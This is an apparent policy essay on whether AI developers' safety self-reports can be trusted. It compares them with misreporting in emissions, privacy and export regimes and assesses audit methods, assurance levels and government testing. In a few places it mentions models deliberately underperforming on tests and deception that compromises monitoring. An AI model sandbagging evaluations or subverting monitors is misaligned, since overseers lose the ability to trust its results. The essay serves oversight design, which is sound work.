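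## How far the older regimes predict AI developers' behaviour

Outsiders have reviewed too few AI safety declarations to calculate how often they are wrong, so any forecast has to rely on evidence from privacy, emissions and export control. That evidence is better for predicting what kinds of mistakes AI developers will make than how many, because the number depends on what each rule requires and whom the inspectors visit, while the pressures behind the mistakes, such as an auditor's wish to keep a client, are much the same everywhere.

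### Formal duties before substantive ones

Anyone can see whether a company has joined a scheme or published a document, but few outsiders can see whether it did the work the document describes. Companies therefore have more reason to join schemes and publish documents than to do the work. Google Play, for example, requires every app developer to fill in a privacy label, but most of the labels researchers tested left something out.

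The AI record supports this prediction. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had made commitments to the White House. All 16 received a point for joining a forum to share information, because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Only seven could show that such a forum shared information about risks, and only two, Google and Inflection, documented a trust and safety team with the resources or authority to deal with problems.

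Secrecy may explain part of the gap, because a company can announce that it has joined a forum more freely than it can publish what it tells other members. But the Future of Life Institute found a similar pattern in safety frameworks, which are public. Five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions.

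### Errors in the company's favour

Companies tend to check alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones, so mistakes in their favour are more likely to go uncorrected, even if nobody lies. This may be one reason large US companies have understated their emissions by more than twice as many tonnes as they have overstated them.

Several of Anthropic's known errors also made its models look safer. Its first search for break-ins by Claude found three cases and missed a fourth. Anthropic explains, reasonably, that it relied on an automated search because there were so many records and it wanted to disclose the cases quickly. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, which probably also supported Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not automate research. Anthropic's public wording on the speed of AI research was more reassuring than its private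 estimate.

These cases fit the prediction but don't establish it. If errors were equally likely to favour or hurt the company, three independent errors would all favour it one time in eight. Reviewers who look for overconfidence will also mostly find errors of that kind. The doubtful claim that Mythos makes employees four times as productive suggests that a company's interest also depends on its audience.

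### Results on the convenient side of a threshold

When the consequences change sharply at a limit, companies and their auditors have a reason to report or produce results just within it. Auditors under Gujarat's usual system reported far more particulate readings just under the legal limit than the back-checks found. Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay under the US export limits.

There are too few AI results to show whether they cluster in the same way, but one does fit. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research was a twofold speed-up, and the company publicly said it was below that threshold when one of its private indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The choice of method can easily move such an estimate across the threshold. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9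 under different methods, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4.

On the other hand, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 could help with known chemical or biological weapons. Both companies could still release their models with safeguards, so these admissions did them relatively little harm.

Developers can also change the threshold, which a factory can't do with a legal limit. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The changes may be improvements, but anyone looking for suspicious results near a threshold has to check whether the threshold has changed.

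### Lenient assessors

An assessor who needs a company's business next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more truthfully when plants could no longer choose or pay them.

METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic, even though Anthropic chose to give it access. But METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for fees. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for assessing AI research at the company, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about 15 interviews.

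An unpaid evaluator can still lose its access, and METR would have much less to publish without it. 春夏冬 reports that during the assessment, Anthropic announced it had given METR's team computers and office space. Evaluators who work inside a company can see more of it, but they may also become reluctant to embarrass the people they work beside. METR's published reviews show no obvious sign of such reluctance.

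A better test will come from auditors that developers hire and pay. Under the White House Accord, six companies have agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026. Until those auditors publish, nobody can say whether this prediction holds for AI.

### Promises dropped quietly

A company earns praise for announcing a promise, but few people notice when it stops mentioning the promise. Jiang and colleagues found that only 12 of the 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020 issued press releases about the outcome, and all 12 had met their targets. Almost a third of the companies stopped mentioning their targets.

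AI developers have also dropped promises, but not very quietly. When four leading developers weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, the Future of Life Institute noticed and journalists covered its findings, including in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive publicly defended his company's change. California also requires large developers to publish their reasons for any material change to a safety framework. The prediction that developers would quietly drop promises is therefore about half right, at least for prominent pledges. They may still drop smaller promises without outsiders noticing.

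Jiang and colleagues found that targets disappeared less often among companies whose emissions received more media coverage, but more often in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure. This may be because companies under legal pressure found it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it. Similarly, an AI developer that could be fined for breaking its own safety framework may remove a demanding promise before it becomes inconvenient.

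### Reasons to expect better

Frontier AI developers are so few that a regulator could examine every leading one each year and avoid the selection effect. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, whereas Safe Harbor had more than 4,000 members.

Frontier AI developers also employ experts, so they are less likely to misunderstand their own tests as badly as some companies in the older regimes misunderstood their obligations or products. Bosch's compliance staff misunderstood the export rule they were applying, and many app developers don't know what their advertising code collects. But experts can still be careless. Researchers found undeclared data practices in 47 of 99 of Google's own apps, and Anthropic left its biological safeguards switched off on its contractors' platforms for almost a year.

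Journalists and researchers watch the leading developers closely, which should make those developers more careful. But attention can also tempt a company to under-report, as Gipper, Sampson and Shi found after climate controversies. Scrutiny probably works best when the people watching can see the evidence, and journalists rarely see a developer's full test results.

Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that some employees join AI developers specifically to prevent disasters. They are likely to look for problems that a compliance department would miss, and to object if managers hide them. Their influence depends on who makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

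### Reasons to expect worse

AI safety has no physical quantity, like a tonne of methane, that someone else could remeasure, so experts can disagree about what the same test results mean. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its assessment could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Publishing that evidence would have let readers judge for themselves, but it might not have settled what the evidence meant.

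Tests of AI models also go out of date quickly, whereas an emissions report for 2025 will be as accurate in ten years as it is today. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of software task that models can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would need. They found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a developer considers its model safe because a dangerous project would take four times as long as the tasks the model can complete. At that pace, new models would close the gap in about seven months.

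Exporters and app developers also have competitors, but few lose as much from a few weeks' delay as AI developers do. Competition has already affected some AI developers' safety policies, which make pledges to pause conditional on what competitors do.

Secrecy makes all these problems harder to detect, because outsiders usually need the developer's cooperation to check its results. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing but can't assess it.

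The leading AI developers will probably make fewer careless mistakes than the average exporter or app developer, but their errors of judgement may be just as common and will be harder to find. Developers that employ few safety staff and publish little have most of the disadvantages and few of the advantages.

### Small companies and trivial faults

An AI developer could fairly object that the older failure rates partly reflect small companies and trivial paperwork faults. Most of the Minnesota companies that failed to report toxic releases were small, and a British exporter can fail an inspection over a missing signature.

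However, large companies have also misreported important figures. Cohen and Rouen (2025) found that 276 of the largest US companies later restated 60% of the 900 emissions disclosures examined. In the comparison with satellite-based estimates, Lepere and colleagues found that 92% of the under-reporting companies were publicly listed and that their average revenue was $6.9 billion. The typical under-reporter's estimated emissions were about three and a half times what it had reported.

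Larger companies in the sample were less likely to under-report, which Lepere and colleagues attribute to closer scrutiny. It is therefore reasonable to expect somewhat better reporting from a large AI developer. But average revenue across the whole sample was $19.6 billion, so the under-reporting in the older record is not just a small-business problem.

### Whether self-reports are worthless

Ignoring self-reports altogether would also be a mistake. British inspectors rated exporters compliant or generally compliant in 142 of 224 routine inspections (63%), even though they focused on priority sites and intelligence leads. Even among Safe Harbor's members, 31% passed all of Galexia's tests.

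A self-report is useful if companies with bad results report something different from companies with good ones. Gujarat's audits under the usual system barely met this standard, because a passing reading lowered the probability of a violation only from 44% to 34%. A failing reading would have been much more informative, since neither the plant nor its auditor had any reason to invent one.

For the same reason, readers can usually trust an AI developer's admission that its model is dangerous more than its assurance that the model is safe. The exception is a developer that wants to impress customers, because reports of a dangerous capability can attract them.

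### Why the rates have no meaningful average

The published rates range from under a fifth to four-fifths, mainly because they count different things.

| Rate | What it counts | Cases examined |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | Inspections that found significant licensing errors | Routine visits to British exporters, partly chosen by risk |
| 27% | Companies reporting emissions at least 20% below an independent estimate | 279 companies whose names matched in two databases |
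| 29% | Pollution readings that auditors falsely reported as compliant | Back-checked plants under Gujarat's usual system |
| 58% | Emissions estimates that companies later changed | Reports by S&P 500 companies |
| 69% | Members that failed at least one of Galexia's tests | All current Safe Harbor members in 2008 |
| 81% | Apps that did something their label omitted | Popular free Android apps |

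The six rates average 47%, but that isn't the error rate of any real group, because the average mixes inspections, companies, readings and apps. It also depends on which studies are included. The first three rates alone average 25%, and the last three 69%.

Changing what is counted can affect the rate just as much within one study. Counting missing data categories instead of faulty labels would give a much lower rate than 81% for the same apps.

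### A conditional estimate

Even without a usable average, we can work out what different assumptions would imply. Suppose developers declare that their models fall below a dangerous-capability threshold, and an outside check catches some of the false declarations but never rejects a true one. The table uses the earlier formula for false claims that survive a check to show what share of the surviving declarations would be false. Both inputs are invented, so the table illustrates how the result depends on them and is not a forecast.

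| False before the check | Check catches 10% | Check catches 50% | Check catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

A reviewer who reads only the developer's report might catch few false declarations. This would barely change the share of declarations that are false, so readers would still have to guess how reliable developers are. A reviewer who repeats the tests with full access might catch most false declarations. Even if developers were wrong half the time, only 9% of the declarations that passed this check would be false. A good check is therefore most valuable when nobody knows how far to trust the developer.

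Even a low rate of false declarations may be too high in AI, because a single error could do far more harm than in the older fields. A false privacy label may expose people's locations to advertisers, but a false declaration about a weapons capability could contribute to many deaths. Suppose 20 declarations pass the check each year and 11% of such declarations are false. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is false is about 90%. If the error rate is 0.5%, that chance falls to about 10%. Most false declarations would not lead to a catastrophe, because someone would also have to misuse the model or the model would have to cause serious harm itself.

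The errors would probably not be independent either. If several developers rely on the same flawed test, their self-assessments may all be right in most years and all be wrong in the same year.

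## Outside checks that would make AI self-assessments credible

Developers who all trust the same flawed test are unlikely to discover the flaw on their own. An outsider might, but only by doing something the developers did not do. Testing the model, repeating the developer's tests, reading the minutes of a release meeting and inspecting computer logs each expose different errors, so how much an outside check adds to a safety claim depends on what the outsider did.

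### Testing the model before release

An outside tester needs the model early enough for a bad result to delay its release. The tester also needs software tools, plenty of attempts, people who understand the danger, such as biologists for biological weapons, and a version of the model without safeguards. With all of these, the tester can correct one of a developer's most likely honest errors, which is doing too little to bring out the model's abilities. Testers who design their own exercises may also find behaviour the developer never looked for, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5.

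The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on its member companies' practices, also covers adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to bypass a model's safeguards. It warns that even expert teams can miss attacks that are discovered only after release, when many more people are looking for them.

A pre-release test covers one version of one model. The developer may later relax a filter or give the model a new tool, and either change can make the model more dangerous without retraining. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors state which version and settings their conclusion covers, and that the conclusion lapse when these change materially. They also warn that a developer's best-behaved product may not be typical of its other models. A favourable test of a public chatbot is weak evidence about a stronger model that only staff can use.

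### Repeating the developer's own tests

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the exact instructions, the scoring rules, the settings and a nearly identical model. The Forum acknowledges that these are often hard to assemble. When assessors do repeat a test, they often find mistakes in how the developer ran it, or find that slightly rewording the instructions changes the scores. A repeat should also expose a developer that left out failed runs or scored answers too leniently.

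An outsider who repeats a bad test will get the same misleading result. If a hacking exercise mostly measures skill at puzzles, a second tester will confirm the score without learning whether the model could break into a real company. Someone also has to review whether each test measures the danger it is supposed to, and whether the developer left out a test it should have run.

### A back-check with numbers

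Suppose a developer bases its report on 40 tests, and an outsider chooses eight at random to repeat. This is the same 20% share that engineers back-checked in the Gujarat experiment. If the developer misstated m of the 40 results and a repeat always reveals a misstatement, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(40 − m, 8) / C(40, 8),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests from n. There are about 77 million possible samples of eight tests. If the developer misstated six results, about 18 million of those samples contain none of the six, so the chance of catching at least one is about 76%. If it misstated only two, the chance is about 36%.

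| Misstated results among the 40 | 8 repeats | 8 repeats, each revealing a misstatement half the time | 16 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 19% | 65% |
| 6 | 76% | 48% | 96% |

The most important assumption is that repeating a test reveals the error. A repeat will reveal a score that the developer copied down wrong, but not a flaw in the test itself. The calculation also assumes that the developer listed every test it ran, that it submitted its results before the outsider drew the sample, and that both tested the same model.

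Honest results can fail a back-check too, because an AI model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the outsider flags any result outside the range that should contain 95% of honest repeats. If the eight results are independent, a developer that reported everything correctly still has a 34% chance of at least one flag. The outsider should run a flagged test more times and accuse the developer only if the gap remains.

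A purely random sample is also as likely to include a trivial test as one used to decide whether a model crosses a weapons threshold. The Forum says that assessors more commonly repeat results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. An outsider could always repeat the three most important tests and draw five of the other 37 at random. A misstatement in one of the three would then certainly be checked, instead of having a 20% chance. The chance of catching at least one of two misstatements among the other 37 tests would fall from 36% to about 26%. This seems worthwhile, because an error in a minor test is less likely to change the developer's conclusion.

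Back-checks are more likely to catch a developer that misstates results repeatedly. A developer that misstated two results in each of four reports would have an 84% chance of being caught at least once, but a single misstatement in one report would have only a 20% chance of discovery. Under California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected fine for that single misstatement would be at most $200,000. A developer that stood to gain more than that would be deterred only if exposure also damaged its reputation or sales.

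### Auditing safety decisions and internal use

A developer can test a model properly and then ignore the result. An auditor needs decision records, incident reports, a list of the models staff use internally, and private interviews with employees to find out whether the developer ignored it.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of a model, of the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring) and of a company's governance (such as who can approve or override a release). They judge that model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but are expensive and go out of date fastest. Governance audits cost less and stay valid longer, because companies change their decision rules less often than their models.

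An auditor examining Anthropic's systems could have compared the company's policy with the settings on each platform and found that the biological safeguards were switched off for its contractors. Someone who tested only the public version of Claude would have missed this. An audit of decisions could also show that a release skipped a required step or that managers dismissed a warning without giving a reason.

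Such an audit would miss a bad judgement that followed the correct procedure. Managers can also make the real decision in a conversation that leaves no record, which is one reason to interview employees and protect those who speak up.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers set up an internal audit team that reports to the board. Its members could see secrets that a company would hesitate to show outsiders and could audit more often. Brundage and colleagues don't consider such a team independent enough to give credible assurance by itself. It would still help the board, which may know little more than the public about how staff ran a test.

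### Plans and thresholds lodged before testing

A developer can also limit its freedom to reinterpret results by filing a test plan with a regulator or auditor before testing begins. The plan would state which tests the developer will run, how many attempts and which tools the model will get, and what score would count as crossing the threshold. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same reason.

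Suppose a model is above a threshold, but each of five reasonable tests has a 30% chance of missing this. A developer that must rely on a single test named in advance will wrongly clear the model 30% of the time. If the tests fail independently, a developer that can run all five and report only the most reassuring result will have a favourable one to publish about 83% of the time. That report would mislead readers even if every published number were correct.

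A plan lodged before Anthropic's manipulation test would have shown readers whether the company had always expected a high score to be inconclusive. If it had, they might have asked why it was running the test.

This check would miss a plan that was weak from the start, such as one that allows the model too few attempts. A developer could also run the tests in secret and file its plan after seeing the results. Testers also need room to add tests later, because models do unexpected things, as long as the report separates the added tests from the planned ones.

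Some plans would contain details that could help an attacker. The developer could keep such a plan private and publish only a hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one word of the plan would change the code, so an auditor could later confirm that the plan was the original without its contents becoming public.

### Records that reveal tampering

A developer can protect its test logs in a similar way. Each new entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so if anyone deletes or alters an old result, the codes no longer match. An outsider must hold a copy of a recent code, because otherwise the developer could change an entry and recalculate all the later codes. With that copy, an auditor could detect a deleted failure or a safety approval that someone altered or inserted afterwards.

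The chain can't correct an entry that was false when written, and it doesn't record events that nobody logged. It would not have preserved the contractors' conversations with Claude, because the faulty setting had switched off logging. It might have shown when somebody changed that setting.

Brundage and colleagues want such records to cover computing power as well. If auditors know how many chips a company has and what each one was doing, a secret training run will show up as unexplained use. For the strictest audits, they suggest taking sample chips apart to look for tampering.

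### The four AI Assurance Levels

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues combine most of these checks into four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At every level, auditors see some non-public information. Their access has to be deep enough to test the developer's claims, and at higher levels it includes the model's inner workings, training records and staff interviews. It also has to be secure, so auditors might use monitored computers on company premises, in a test environment that the developer can't observe. A developer that learned the auditors' tests could train its next model to pass them.

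| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through a software interface, and a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, test logs, computing records, safety documents and interviews | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
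| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At level 1, auditors run their own tests but accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They might report that, in three weeks, they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the developer's tests, check whether managers followed the release rules, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

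At level 3, auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen and may examine anything that worries them. The developer can't pay them directly. At level 4, several teams work on the assumption that the developer may be trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it provides meaningful evidence beyond the developer's own assessment. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first examples of a level 1 audit. They want level 2 soon for the most advanced developers, whose models may pose the greatest risks. A level 1 audit reveals little about such a company as a whole and would probably miss a gap between its documents and its practice.

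The record in privacy, emissions and export control supports aiming for level 2. Many companies in these fields were careless, reported selectively or read the rules in their own favour, and level 2 auditors look directly for carelessness and selective reporting. They might not have uncovered the alleged Super Micro scheme, in which insiders staged a warehouse for inspectors. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with more than $500 million in revenue less than 0.2% of that revenue.

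These costs are the proposal's own estimates and are very uncertain. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from a rule requiring audits. That is a reason to check the estimates, but the distinction between the levels is no less useful.

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic had several features of level 2, such as staff interviews. But it covered only one risk and did not include the planned check of computing power records, which level 2 auditors are supposed to see.

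### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside evaluators currently rely on charitable donations and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into alternatives but do not choose one, because there is little evidence beyond studies such as the Gujarat experiment.

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to choose and pay its auditor. This can begin quickly, and the companies that signed the White House Accord are doing it. Auditors could reduce the resulting bias by publishing their terms, refusing fees that depend on the result and limiting how much they earn from any one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is when one client provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. AI auditors would struggle to stay below that level, since a firm with six equal clients earns about 17% of its fees from each.

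Developers could instead pay into a common pool, and an independent administrator would randomly assign the auditors. If six developers each needed three level 2 audits a year at $1 million per audit, each would contribute $3 million. This option most resembles the reformed system in Gujarat, where auditors became much more truthful. However, if the developers controlled the administrator, they could collectively choose lenient auditors. Random assignment would also make little difference in a specialty with only two qualified firms.

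A government body doesn't depend on developers for business, and it can use secret information about weapons. A legislature could also give it the right to demand access. But a government body is vulnerable to political pressure, for instance from ministers who want a national company to succeed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a compromise for the US government's classified cyber tests. Federally funded research centres, whose contracts restrict outside work, would do the assessment, and officials would make the final decision.

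An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a good reason to want an accurate audit, although it might accept a lenient one to win a customer. The policy also limits how much the insurer can lose. A policy with a $500 million limit would cover only 1% of a $50 billion catastrophe, and none of it if the policy excluded AI. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate losses, such as data breaches, than to the disasters that dangerous-capability tests are meant to prevent.

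Auditors depend on developers for access no matter who pays them, so a common pool would work best if participating developers could not refuse the auditor assigned to them. Someone should also recheck a sample of the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve.

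### What government institutes test

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and misuse, usually before release. Brundage and colleagues report that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and that it publishes more about its methods and findings than other government testers. But developers give it access voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only new legislation could give it the power to compel access.

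This became a practical problem in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the White House had asked the two companies not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Both companies had launched new models on 22 September. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the US government reversed its request in October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. That is long enough for the institute to miss the period when its results could most easily have changed a release.

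The US Department of Commerce's testing centre has agreements with five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and MeriTalk reports that the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that officials can test models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. As described, this is good access, and it covers xAI, which publishes little about its own testing.

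The public learns much less from the American centre. Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) describes a reported order to stop publishing capability reports. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Scale, a partner company, still published a test of chemistry risks in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test as an aid for government agencies.

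The separate voluntary programme tests models' hacking abilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, helps set the programme's classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. The government has also refused to release key documents about the programme after a freedom of information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

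Officials may therefore know whether a developer's self-assessment is accurate while everyone else still has to take the developer's word. A government institute could publish whether it agrees with the developer about each threshold without revealing how to build a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic already announce when their models cross some of these thresholds, so publishing the institute's view would usually add little risk.

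### Developers' concerns

The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment where appropriate, but raises several difficulties, starting with security. Every extra person who sees a model's weights or the details of a weapons test could leak them or become a target for thieves. The Forum therefore wants assessors to prove they can protect sensitive material, and to receive only what they need.

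This is a strong argument against handing out copies of a model, but a weaker one against letting an auditor read score sheets or minutes in a company office. Banks and law firms already review confidential documents under similar restrictions when one company buys another. Software may eventually help too. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the British institute used protected hardware to keep both the model and the tests secret. The trial involved only small systems not in commercial use.

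The Forum is also right that few organisations can do this work well. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluators and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. But there are also few frontier developers. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. At that rate, reviewing four risks a year at each of six developers would need fewer than 20 people. The real number would be higher, because biological risks would need different specialists and other developers might be less helpful than Anthropic. The shortage of auditors is a better reason to start with the most advanced developers than to postpone auditing.

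Finally, the Forum points out that the lack of common technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. That matters more to a customer choosing between two models than to a back-checker checking whether one developer reported its own tests correctly, because the back-checker uses the developer's method. Shared tools are also emerging. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software.

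The Forum's preferred arrangement also has a weakness, because it lets the developer decide when and how thoroughly outsiders look. It describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, but a developer that expects bad news could sincerely decide that the model isn't ready for assessment yet.

### What is possible now

Most of these checks need permission and money more than new technology. Outsiders can already test models before release, repeat a sample of the developer's tests, read decision records and interview staff. A developer could lodge its next test plan now. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 audits to become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and agreed on methods.

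Other checks need more research. Auditors need a reliable way to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use, though early tools can detect some changes from the model's answers. They also need better ways to detect when a model deliberately underperforms in tests, since repeating the test might produce another low score. Protected test environments still need to work with full-sized commercial models, and nobody can yet account for a large developer's computing power well enough to rule out secret training. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment, and they called both dates uncertain.

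The companies now hiring auditors under the White House Accord could write contracts that let the auditor choose which tests to repeat, see the records behind each release decision, and publish its conclusions without the company's approval. They could adopt all three terms without waiting for new research.
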